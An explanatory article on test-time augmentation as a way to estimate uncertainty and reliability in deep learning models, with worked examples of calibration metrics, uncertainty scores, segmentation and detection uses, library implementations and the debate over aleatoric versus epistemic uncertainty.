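# Test-time augmentation as a measure of uncertainty and reliability in deep learning

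## What test-time augmentation is and what it is meant to measure

Test-time augmentation runs a trained neural network on several altered copies of one input. A photograph might be flipped, rotated by a few degrees, cropped or brightened, and a question might be reworded. The network's weights, the numbers that training fits to examples, stay the same throughout. The user averages the outputs to get a prediction and treats their spread, meaning how much they differ, as a sign of how far to trust it.

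The alterations must be label-preserving transformations, meaning they leave the correct answer unchanged or change it in a known way that the user can undo. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat. If the task is to outline the cat, the outline will be mirrored too, and the user flips it back before comparing outlines.

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell melanoma from nevus (an ordinary mole), and the networks matched dermatologists on the usual benchmarks. The team then took photographs of 101 lesions from the remote-diagnosis service of a veterans' hospital in San Francisco, and reran one network after rotating or flipping each picture or changing its brightness or contrast. For 16 of the lesions, some versions of the picture scored above the cut-off for suspected melanoma and others below it. Across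 the team's test sets, the share of such lesions ranged from 6.5% to 22%. The median change in the predicted probability was only 0.014, which suggests that most reversals came from lesions already close to the cut-off. These reversals occurred even though training had included rotated and brightened pictures.

Rotating a photograph of a mole does not change whether the mole is malignant. So if a network gives opposite verdicts on two rotated copies of the same photograph, we know without a biopsy that one verdict is wrong. Agreement does not show that the verdict is right, because a network can make the same mistake on every copy. Young and colleagues put such lesions in a separate category, "consistently wrong".

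### Why the network's own probability is not enough

A classifier already outputs something that looks like a confidence. Its last step computes one raw score, called a logit, for each possible class, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

For two classes with logits of 3 and 1, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and researchers call that probability the confidence.

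The formula does not ensure that predictions given a value of 0.88 are right 88% of the time. The outputs always sum to 1, so a photograph of something absent from training still gets a full set of probabilities over the network's classes. Training also distorts the probabilities. It adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label on the training examples. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explained that a large network that already classifies nearly all of those examples correctly can keep improving its training score just by becoming more confident. On new images, the paper's 110-layer network had an average confidence well above its accuracy.

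That network lacked calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often predictions are right. Of a hundred predictions made at 0.8 confidence, about eighty should be correct. The old rule of thumb that modern networks are overconfident no longer holds in general. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found several newer types of image model that were both accurate and well calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that more recent models were underconfident on the kind of data they had trained on. A user therefore cannot discount every probability by a fixed amount, because the size and direction of the error depend on the model and the data.

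### Two kinds of uncertainty, and the usual ways to estimate them

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes the aim of uncertainty estimation as a model that can in effect answer "I don't know" to a request beyond its abilities. A model can be uncertain for two broad reasons.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and more training data would not remove it. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2021) gives the example of a city and a forest, which can produce nearly the same temperature reading. A network that receives only the temperature cannot tell them apart.

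Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model could reduce it. For example, Young and colleagues tested their melanoma network on pictures of actinic and seborrheic keratoses, two skin conditions absent from its training. The network's confidence that a picture showed melanoma was about as high for keratoses as for real melanomas, so this confidence did not indicate that the keratoses were unfamiliar. Training on labelled pictures of keratoses would have helped.

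Two other methods dominate the literature on estimating uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at every step. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but in this method they keep it on, run the same input many times (often on the order of a hundred), and measure how much the outputs disagree. A deep ensemble is several networks trained separately on the same task from different random starting points. The user averages their predictions and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

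Dropout and ensembles vary the network and hold the input still, whereas test-time augmentation varies the input and leaves the network unchanged. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), dropout samples disturbances of the weights, while altered copies of the input test whether a prediction is stable under changes that should not affect the answer. Dropout also needs access to the inside of the network, and an ensemble needs repeated training. Hospitals that buy commercial radiology software usually have neither, as Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026) observe in *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*. They can still use test-time augmentation, because it only requires sending in a dozen or more altered copies of a scan and reading off the scores.

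Test-time augmentation shares the abbreviation TTA with test-time *adaptation*, so a literature search will return papers on both. Adaptation changes the model while it is in use, whereas augmentation leaves the weights fixed. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026), for instance, updates a small subset of a forecasting network's parameters as new market data arrive. The two techniques can be combined. For numerical forecasts, the same method measures the spread across altered copies of the data and skips the gradient updates when the spread is unusually high.

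### Where the technique came from

Augmentation began as a way for developers to enlarge small training sets by adding flipped, cropped and rotated versions of existing pictures. They soon began using altered copies after training as well. When Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 with AlexNet, they averaged the network's output over ten crops and mirror images of each photograph. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, describe such multi-crop evaluation as standard procedure in the contest.

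For several years people used test-time augmentation only to improve accuracy, averaging the outputs and ignoring how much they disagreed. In 2018 Murat Seçkin Ayhan and Philipp Berens used that disagreement to measure uncertainty, making 128 altered copies of each retinal photograph. According to the systematic review *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, their uncertainty score was the interquartile range of the outputs, which is the width of the range containing the middle half of the values. In the same year, Wang, Li and colleagues extended the idea to segmentation, the labelling of every pixel in a scan, and gave it a mathematical derivation in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*.

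### Three demands and how to score them

People now use test-time augmentation to improve predictions, to get calibrated probabilities, and to flag individual predictions that may be wrong. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others, so each needs its own measure.

Test-time augmentation can be used to improve predictions. The simplest measure of improvement is accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. Medical studies often prefer the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it does not depend on a single cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Averaging predictions over altered copies of the input often improves performance, but it did not improve the AUROC of Young and colleagues'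 melanoma network.

**A truthful probability.** The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. If $q_i$ is that probability for input number $i$, the log-likelihood over $n$ inputs is

$$\mathrm{LL} = \frac{\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_n}{n}$$

The log-likelihood is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. A probability of 0.9 on the true label contributes −0.11, while a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6, so one confident mistake outweighs about forty good predictions. The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes less heavily. It is the squared difference between each class's predicted probability and its true value (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest), averaged over classes and inputs, and lower is better. With two classes, the same two predictions score 0.01 and 0.98. Some papers don't divide by the number of classes,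 so Brier scores from different papers may be on different scales.

Both of these mix calibration with accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) tries to isolate calibration. It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, and in each bin $B_m$ compares the average confidence with the share of correct answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

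Suppose a classifier with ten classes makes 100 predictions, and three bins of equal width hold them as follows.

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The ECE is 0.01 + 0.00 + 0.09 = 0.10. If all 100 predictions from the same model go in a single bin, average confidence is 0.72, accuracy is 0.64, and the ECE drops to 0.08, because the underconfidence at the bottom of the confidence range cancels part of the overconfidence at the top. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, Le and colleagues used 10, and Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions in each, so ECE values from different papers are not directly comparable.

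Ashukha and colleagues raise a worse problem, that a useless model can have a perfect ECE. If ten classes are equally common and a model gives each a probability of 10% on every input, its confidence and accuracy are both 0.1, so its ECE is zero.

Temperature scaling is the standard way to fix poor calibration. It divides all the logits by one number $T$ before the softmax, using the $T$ that gives the best log-likelihood on labelled data held back from training. In the earlier example, $T = 2$ turns logits of 3 and 1 into 1.5 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73. Dividing by $T$ doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. Hekler and colleagues found that it reduced the ECE of ConvNeXt, one of the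 recent underconfident models, from 0.094 to 0.016 on ImageNet.

Temperature scaling is weak under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. When Hekler and colleagues severely corrupted the test images, scaling worsened the calibration of EVA, another recent model. Young and colleagues also scaled their melanoma network. Based on its accuracy on held-back development data, they expected 90.7% accuracy on the veterans' hospital photographs, but they observed 77.2%.

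Because temperature scaling takes so little compute, Ashukha and colleagues argue that comparisons between methods should assume it. Their calibrated log-likelihood is each method's log-likelihood at its best temperature. They found that without this step, the ranking of methods can change with the temperature each one happens to have. To avoid giving up training data, they split the test set randomly in half, fit the temperature on one half and score the other, then swap, and average over five such splits. Across their models, calibrated log-likelihood correlated with accuracy at above 0.95, so a gain in it may be largely a gain in accuracy.

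The results of Le and colleagues show that test-time augmentation can improve calibration without improving ranking. On scans for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), their best way of combining predictions on altered copies cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.239 to 0.109. The model did not get better at ranking patients with clots above patients without, and with one combination rule its ranking score fell slightly, from 0.651 to 0.635.

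A model can be perfectly calibrated even when its confidence is no help in finding errors. If it assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every prediction and is right 70% of the time, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its confidence scores can't be used to tell the good predictions from the bad. In selective prediction, a doctor accepts the model's answer when it is confident enough and passes the other cases to a person. This requires a score that ranks the likely errors first.

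AUROC measures this too, with wrong predictions taking the place of diseased patients. Suppose a model makes five predictions, and the spread across copies is 0.30 and 0.10 for the two wrong ones and 0.12, 0.05 and 0.02 for the three right ones. The wrong prediction has the larger spread in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right prediction, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the spreads, so their scale doesn't matter.

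Ashukha and colleagues point out that the AUROC for detecting one model's errors cannot be compared with another's, because each model makes different mistakes and so sets a different detection problem. Two scores for the *same* model's predictions can be compared, and the natural alternative to the spread is the top probability, which needs only one run. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) compared the top probability of image classifiers with a score that combines how often the label stays the same under six mild alterations and how far the confidence moves. On clean images, the top probability was on average the better error detector in every family of models they tried. The consistency score added information in some settings where the confidence was misleading, such as images with added noise.

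## From altered copies to an uncertainty score

Test-time augmentation needs only a trained network, some label-preserving transformations and a loop. For one input $x$ and a network $f$, the steps are:

1. Choose the transformations, such as flips, small rotations or added noise.
2. Make $N$ copies $T_1(x), \dots, T_N(x)$, either by drawing transformations at random or by working through a fixed list.
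3. Run the network on each copy and keep the probabilities as well as the winning labels.
4. Undo the transformation on any output that has a position, such as a mask or a box.
5. Average the outputs to get the prediction.
6. Measure how much the outputs differ.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are

$$p^{(n)} = T_n^{-1}\bigl(f(T_n(x))\bigr), \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p^{(n)}$$

where $T_n^{-1}$ reverses the transformation. For a plain classifier it does nothing, because the label "melanoma" has no position in the picture.

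Wang and colleagues, whose network outlined the fetal brain in MRI slices, drew their transformations at random. Each copy of a slice got a possible flip along each axis, a rotation, a rescaling to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its size, and faint noise. The rotation could be by any angle because a fetus can lie in any direction. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, which traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina, uses a fixed list of six versions: the original picture, its two mirror images, and rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

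Some users replace the average in step 5 with a majority vote. Wang and colleagues gave each pixel the label that the model predicted for most copies. The two rules can disagree. If the model predicts disease probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 for three copies, the average of 0.57 points to disease, but the majority vote does not.

### Undoing the transformation

If the user forgets to flip a mirrored outline back, the same pixel stands for different tissue in different outputs, and the spread reflects the flip instead of the network's uncertainty. The same happens when a network predicts coordinates. Suppose it places a landmark 30 mm from the left edge of a 100 mm wide image and, in the mirrored copy, correctly places it at 70 mm. The two answers agree, but their standard deviation is 20 mm unless the user flips the second one back.

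Only transformations that move pixels need undoing, so noise, blur and brightness changes can be left alone. The recipe in *Test-time augmentation (TTA)*, a documentation page for the medical-imaging library TorchIO, records the transformations applied to each copy, reverses the geometric ones on the output and skips the rest. Cropping needs care because the network never receives the removed part of the image. TorchIO reverses a crop by padding the output with zeros, so a tumour in the missing strip is marked "no tumour", and a plain average counts that as a prediction. It would be safer to average each pixel only over the copies that contain it.

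Flips and quarter turns can be reversed exactly, because on a grid of square pixels they move every pixel onto a grid position. A rotation by 10 degrees sends most pixels to points between grid positions, so the software has to interpolate, which means estimating each new value from neighbouring pixels or copying the nearest one. It interpolates once to rotate the picture and again to rotate the output back. In a mask, the second interpolation puts some pixels on the wrong side of the border.

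Bisbal, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware automated labeling of intracranial arteries using deep learning*, measured this error without any network. They took a hand-labelled scan of one healthy volunteer's brain arteries, applied 100 random combinations of rotations (up to 18 degrees around each axis) and shifts (up to 5 voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels), and then reversed each one. After the standard reversal, an average of 5.10% of voxels had the wrong label. These errors lay along the vessel borders and inflated the uncertainty map there, so even a perfect network would look uncertain at the borders. The share would probably be lower for a large organ, because thin arteries have more border for their size.

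They fixed this by calculating where each artery voxel of the original scan lands in the rotated copy, rounding to the nearest voxel, and reading off the label there. This cut the error to 0.09% and made the uncertainty map cleaner. It made no significant difference to the accuracy of the final labels, probably because a majority vote over seven copies already removes most stray border errors.

Even quarter turns can be inexact when voxels are not cubes. The voxels in the second dataset of Bisbal and colleagues measure 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.8 mm, so a quarter turn that swaps a short side with the long one requires interpolation.

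### Four ways to score the copies

Take a classifier with two classes, disease and no disease, and let $p^{(n)}$ be the probability of disease on copy $n$. Three of the four common scores use entropy, which measures how undecided a probability is:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 0 bits when $p$ is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at $p = 0.5$. With more than two classes, the formula sums $-p_k \log_2 p_k$ over all of them. The scores are:

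- the standard deviation of the probabilities, $\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (p^{(n)} - \bar p)^2}$
- the entropy of the averaged probability, $H(\bar p)$
- the mutual information, $H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_n H(p^{(n)})$, which is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies
- the vote entropy, $H(v)$, where $v$ is the share of copies on which the predicted label is "disease"

The table applies them to four images with four copies each. The cut-off for "disease" is 0.5.

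| Image | Probabilities on the copies | Average | Standard deviation | Entropy of average (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Vote entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.971 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.971 | 0.42 | 1 |
| C | 0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.0003 | 1 |
| D | 0.99, 0.99, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.778 | 0.24 | 0 |

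Images A and B have the same average prediction and so the same entropy of the average, although the predictions for A's copies are identical and those for B's copies conflict. The entropy of the average is high whenever the final probability is close to 0.5, whatever the reason, so it is not strictly a measure of spread. It helps identify doubtful predictions, but it doesn't show whether altering the image changed the prediction.

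The standard deviation and the mutual information do show that, since both are zero for A and large for B. However, a score of zero makes A look reliable, even though a probability of 0.6 is a weak prediction. A user who relies on either score should also look at the average probability.

Mutual information is the amount we would learn about the predicted label by finding out which copy the network had received. For A we would learn nothing, since every copy gives the same probability. For B, knowing the copy would reduce the entropy from 0.971 bits to an average of 0.549, so we would learn 0.422 bits. *ValUES* (2024), a framework for testing uncertainty methods in segmentation, defines the score for augmented copies this way, treating the transformation as a random variable.

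Vote entropy uses only the labels, so it is the only one of the four scores that works with a product that returns a label but no probability. Ignoring the probabilities also makes it crude. The probabilities for image C hardly move, but they straddle the cut-off, so vote entropy is at its maximum. For image D, the probability falls from near certainty to almost 50% on half the copies, but vote entropy is zero because all four labels are the same. Vote entropy can also take only a few values when there are few copies. With four copies and two classes, it can be 0, 0.81 or 1 bit, so many images tie. Wang and colleagues chose entropy over variance because variance describes a distribution poorly when the outputs fall into separate clusters.

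All four scores are close to zero when every copy gets a probability of 0.99 for the wrong class.

Standard deviation and mutual information weigh the same change in a prediction differently. Predictions of 0.45 and 0.55 for two altered copies have a standard deviation of 0.05, as do predictions of 0.90 and 1.00, but the mutual information is 0.007 bits for the first pair and 0.052 bits for the second, which is closer to certainty. In practice, the choice seems to have little effect on how cases are ranked. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) reports a Kendall correlation of 0.85 to 0.98 between the two scores' rankings of test samples, where 1 means an identical order. The repeated predictions there came from dropout, ensembles and Bayesian networks (which learn a distribution for each weight), so the result may not carry over fully to altered inputs.

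*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* argues against variance, the square of the standard deviation, on the ground that it is highest near an average of 0.5 whether or not the passes agree. This is true of $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, the variance of a yes-or-no label, but not of the variance across copies, which is zero whenever the copies agree, as with image A. The paper uses variance across copies for its augmented pictures.

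Some papers use a fifth quantity, the average entropy of the predictions for the separate copies. *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2025) made 50 altered copies of each CT scan and, as its wording suggests, averaged the entropies of the individual predictions. This score is 0.971 bits for image A and 0.549 for image B, so it ranks image B as less uncertain even though the predictions for its copies contradict each other. The paper used the score to compare models under the same disturbances, but it would be a poor way to detect unstable predictions.

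Scores from different papers may also differ because of how they are calculated. Wang and colleagues use the natural logarithm for entropy, so 1 bit becomes 0.69 nats. Some software divides by $N-1$ instead of $N$ when calculating the standard deviation, which raises the value for image B from 0.35 to 0.40.

### Masks, boxes and measurements

In segmentation, the user can calculate any of these scores for every pixel. This produces an uncertainty map, an image in which bright areas mark pixels whose predicted label changes between altered copies.

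A doctor often needs one number for a whole organ or tumour. Wang and colleagues used the volume variation coefficient (VVC). They measured the volume of the structure in each copy's mask, and divided the standard deviation of the volumes by their mean:

$$\mathrm{VVC} = \frac{\sigma_V}{\mu_V}$$

If the tumour volumes predicted from four altered copies are 90, 100, 100 and 110 cubic centimetres, the mean is 100, the standard deviation is 7.1, and the VVC is 0.07. A tumour with a tenth of the volume and the same relative variation also has a VVC of 0.07, because the score does not depend on the structure's size.

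The VVC also doesn't depend on the structure's location, which is a weakness. Suppose the network marks 100 pixels as tumour in each of two copies, but only 50 of them are the same. The volumes are equal, so the VVC is 0. Comparing the masks directly detects this disagreement, and Gawlikowski and colleagues list the average Dice score as one way to do so. The Dice score of two masks is twice their shared area divided by the sum of their areas. Here it is 0.5, while identical masks would score 1. The VVC is also undefined when the network finds nothing in any copy, because the mean volume is then zero.

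Another way to get one number is to summarize the uncertainty map. The simplest rule is to add up all the pixels, but *ValUES* found that in images with a single object, the total rises with the object's size. One likely reason is that uncertain pixels lie mostly along the border, and large objects have longer borders. A large, well-outlined tumour can then get a higher uncertainty score than a small one that the network got wrong. *ValUES* tested two alternatives. One slides a window (10 × 10 pixels in a 2D image) over the map and keeps the highest total. The other averages only the pixels above a threshold. Neither was best in every case. On one set of lung scans, when the task was to spot scans unlike the training data, results varied more between summary rules than across all the other choices in the set-up. *ValUES* recommends trying several rules, since this step takes very little computation.

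When a network outputs separate objects, they must be matched across copies before averaging. *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) uses Mask2Former, a segmentation network that returns a fixed number of candidate objects in no particular order. The fourth candidate for one copy may be the same car as the twenty-first for the next, so averaging by position in the list would mix cars with pedestrians. *U-SEG* therefore pairs each candidate with the one in the neighbouring copy whose mask is closest, then averages the matched candidates.

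Object detectors draw a box around each object and give it a class, and they need the same matching. Magalhães (2022), in *Aleatoric Uncertainty with Test-Time Augmentation for Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, changed the contrast, brightness, gamma and sharpness of road pictures, which leaves the boxes in place. The method groups boxes from different copies if they overlap enough, measured as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Each group gives a distribution over classes and a spread of box coordinates. Low overlap thresholds gave the best results for position and high ones for class, possibly because a low threshold includes boxes that lie further off, which belong in an accurate estimate of the position, while a high one excludes boxes drawn around a neighbouring object of another class.

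The spread within a group of matching detections doesn't account for copies in which the detector missed the object. If a detector finds a pedestrian in only two of eight copies and draws the same box both times, the spread is zero. The user also has to count the copies in which the detector found the object.

For regression, where the network outputs a number such as a patient's age, the prediction is the average of the outputs across the altered copies, and the uncertainty is their standard deviation, in the same units. Estimates of 60, 62, 61 and 59 years from four copies of an X-ray average to 60.5, with a standard deviation of 1.1 years. An ordinary regression network outputs only the estimate, with no measure of uncertainty. Some networks also predict a variance for each answer. The total variance is then the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the answers across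 copies, just as the entropy of the average is the average entropy plus the mutual information. The standard deviation across copies is not the typical error of the estimate, because it leaves out any error that all the copies share.

### How many copies, and what they cost

With random transformations, a second run on the same image gives a slightly different score. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, the estimated standard deviation is itself uncertain by a fraction of about

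$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(N-1)}}$$

With 20 copies, the estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 16%, so if the true value is 0.10, about a third of the estimates will be off by more than 0.016. This error doesn't matter when separating an image with a standard deviation of 0.02 from one with 0.30, but it can easily reverse the order of 0.09 and 0.11. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many copies.

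The probabilities across an image's altered copies are often not normally distributed. Many images get nearly the same output on almost every copy and a very different one on a few. If 5% of the possible rotations change the predicted class, the chance that $N$ random rotations include none of them is $0.95^N$.

| Copies | Typical error of the standard deviation | Chance of missing a flip that affects 5% of copies |
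|---|---|---|
| 7 | 29% | 70% |
| 10 | 24% | 60% |
| 20 | 16% | 36% |
| 50 | 10% | 8% |
| 128 | 6% | 0.1% |

Published studies have used numbers of copies across this whole range. Bisbal and colleagues used 7, *Uncertainty-Aware Segmentation Quality Prediction via Deep Learning Bayesian Modeling* (2025) used 10 random rotations, the CT study used 50, and Ayhan and Berens used 128. The accuracy of Wang and colleagues' networks stopped improving at about 20 copies for fetal brains and 40 for brain tumours, but this result is for the averaged prediction and doesn't show how steady the spread was. Gawlikowski and colleagues list how many copies are needed for a good uncertainty estimate as an open question.

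Using few copies also biases the scores downwards. The variance with $N$ in the denominator is on average $(N-1)/N$ of its true value, so it is 10% too low with 10 copies and 2% too low with 50. Mutual information behaves in much the same way. A threshold tuned with 10 copies will therefore flag somewhat too many cases if the hospital later switches to 50.

With a fixed set of symmetries, the user runs every member of the set, so the score has no sampling error and is the same each time. A square picture has eight symmetries: four rotations, each with or without a mirror flip. A segmentation toolkit from the GitHub group dsgoficial offers all eight or a smaller set of four. For three-dimensional images, Connectomics' *test augmentor* has a set of 16, made from three flips and a swap of two axes, and a reduced set of 4. A fixed set also limits the number of copies, and running them again adds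 no information. The score measures only how much the output depends on those particular flips and turns. A network that handles all eight orientations alike but fails at a tilt of 10 degrees gets a spread near zero.

Averaging over all eight symmetries also makes the prediction independent of the picture's orientation, because turning the picture only changes the order of the copies. The six transformations in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* leave out the two diagonal mirror images. Turning the input by 90 degrees would replace the two ordinary mirror images with the diagonal ones, so the average could change.

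Each copy needs one run of the network, called a forward pass. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, one pass took 0.08 seconds per retinal picture, six augmented copies took 0.86 seconds, and 30 dropout passes took 2.65 seconds. The six copies took almost eleven times as long as one pass, perhaps because turning the pictures and their outputs also takes time. A graphics processor can run several copies at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation. Combining methods multiplies the number of passes. In Smith and Ferrie's example, three dropout samples combined with a horizontal flip need six passes. An extra second of computing hardly matters for one patient's scan, but Gawlikowski and colleagues point to satellite imagery, where a network may have to process the whole globe on a limited budget.

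### Ready-made code

MONAI, an open-source toolkit for deep learning on medical images, has a class that carries out the whole procedure. It makes 10 copies by default, runs the network, reverses the geometric changes, and returns the majority label, mean and standard deviation for each voxel, along with a single number for the whole image called the VVC. An earlier release stopped with an error if it could not reverse one of the random transformations, but later code only prints a warning. If that transformation is geometric and the user ignores the warning, the results will be computed from misaligned masks.

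MONAI's VVC differs from the coefficient that Wang and colleagues defined, even though its documentation cites their paper. The code pools all voxels of all copies and divides their standard deviation by their mean. Suppose a tumour fills a tenth of the image and all 10 copies give the same mask. A tenth of the pooled values are ones and the rest are zeros, so the mean is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.3, and MONAI returns 3. The original formula gives 0 because the tumour's volume is the same in every copy. MONAI's number mostly reflects how much of the image the structure fills, rising as the structure gets smaller. Users who want the original coefficient can have the class return the separate outputs, then calculate the volumes and the coefficient themselves.

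lightning-uq-box's *Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.inference_time_augmentation* covers classification and regression. By default, it makes four predictions, one each for the original image, two flipped copies, and a copy with slightly changed colour. The code does not reverse the flips, which is fine for predicting a class label but wrong for predicting a coordinate. If the underlying model returns its own uncertainty estimate along with its prediction, the code defeats the purpose of the method by averaging those estimates over the copies and leaving out how much the predictions differ between copies.

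## What kind of uncertainty the disagreement represents

Researchers disagree about whether the spread of predictions across augmented copies measures aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. A large spread is a reason to doubt a prediction in either case, but the sensible response depends on the cause. If the uncertainty is aleatoric, for instance because a medical scan is blurred, the hospital can take another scan or ask a second radiologist. If it is epistemic, the developers can retrain the network on more examples.

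### The derivation behind the aleatoric label

Ayhan and Berens called the spread aleatoric in the title of their 2018 paper, and Wang and colleagues then gave the label a mathematical basis. They start from the fact that a scan is only one of many pictures the scanner could have taken of the same patient. The head might have lain at another angle, with different noise in the image. They write the observed image $X$ as

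$$X = \mathcal{T}_\beta(X_0) + e$$

where $X_0$ is a hidden image of the same object in some other position, $\mathcal{T}_\beta$ is a transformation with parameters $\beta$ (an angle, say, or a scale), and $e$ is noise. Scanners also blur images and lose fine detail, but Wang and colleagues leave this out because it matters less for recognition.

Nobody knows $\beta$ and $e$ for a particular scan, so Wang and colleagues give each a prior, a probability distribution over its plausible values. They use a uniform prior over the full circle for the angle of the fetal head and a normal prior for the noise.

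Rearranging the equation gives the hidden image:

$$X_0 = \mathcal{T}_\beta^{-1}(X - e)$$

A network $f$ with weights $\theta$ turns the hidden image into a mask, $Y_0 = f(\theta, X_0)$. A mask moves with its image, so the mask for the observed scan is $Y = \mathcal{T}_\beta(Y_0)$. Putting these together:

$$Y = \mathcal{T}_\beta\Bigl(f\bigl(\theta, \mathcal{T}_\beta^{-1}(X - e)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Since $\beta$ and $e$ are random, $Y$ has a distribution $p(Y \mid X)$. Computing it exactly would mean integrating over every angle, scale and noise pattern, so Wang and colleagues instead draw $\beta_n$ and $e_n$ from the priors, compute the resulting mask $y_n$, and repeat this $N$ times. At each pixel, the majority vote is the prediction and the entropy of the votes measures its uncertainty.

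This sampling undoes an assumed transformation on the image and reapplies it to the output, whereas ordinary test-time augmentation transforms the image and undoes the transformation on the output. The two are equivalent for flips and uniformly random rotations, because a flip is its own inverse and the inverse of a uniformly random rotation is also a uniformly random rotation.

The disagreement is labelled aleatoric because only $\beta$ and $e$, which belong to the image, change between runs, while the weights $\theta$ stay the same. For the epistemic part, Wang and colleagues use Monte Carlo dropout, which varies $\theta$.

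### What the derivation assumes

The priors on the transformations have to match how images are acquired. A uniform prior on the rotation angle makes sense for fetal images because a fetus can lie at any angle. For chest X-rays, it would include upside-down chests that no radiographer produces, and disagreement among a network's predictions on those has no bearing on the patient.

The sampling also has to recover something like the hidden image, which works for a rotation but not for noise. Without the rotation, $X = X_0 + e$. Each run subtracts a new random draw $e_n$ instead of the actual noise $e$, so the network receives $X_0 + e - e_n$, which is noisier than the image the scanner produced. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the combined noise $e - e_n$ has a standard deviation of $0.05 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.071$.

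The equation $Y_0 = f(\theta, X_0)$ treats the network's output on the hidden image as the right answer, and this assumption undermines the label. If the network were right about every hidden image, and all the sampled images showed the same brain clearly, every run would return the same mask and the entropy would be zero. Spread can arise only if the network is wrong on some of the copies or an alteration has destroyed information that the answer depends on. Flips and quarter turns destroy no information, so any spread they produce comes from the network's errors.

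Calling this disagreement aleatoric fits badly with the term's usual meaning. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, defines aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true distribution of labels for each input. That person would not change a diagnosis because the photograph had been rotated.

Aleatoric uncertainty also has sources that altered copies may not reveal. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) gives the example of label noise. Two experts may mark the same scan differently, and one expert may mark it differently on two days. A network trained on the average of their marks can predict that average for every copy, so its predictions show no spread.

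### The case for calling it epistemic

Hu, Worrall and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Uncertainty Quantification for Segmentation with Multiple Annotations*, objected early on that Ayhan and Berens's method appeared to compute epistemic uncertainty. They considered the pixel-by-pixel variance among human graders the best available measure of aleatoric uncertainty in segmentation. If two of four graders mark a pixel as part of a lesion, the variance is 0.25, and if all four agree, it is zero. They trained a network with this variance as a target. On lung nodules, its uncertainty maps correlated at 0.67 with the graders' disagreement, compared with 0.60 for an earlier method without this target.

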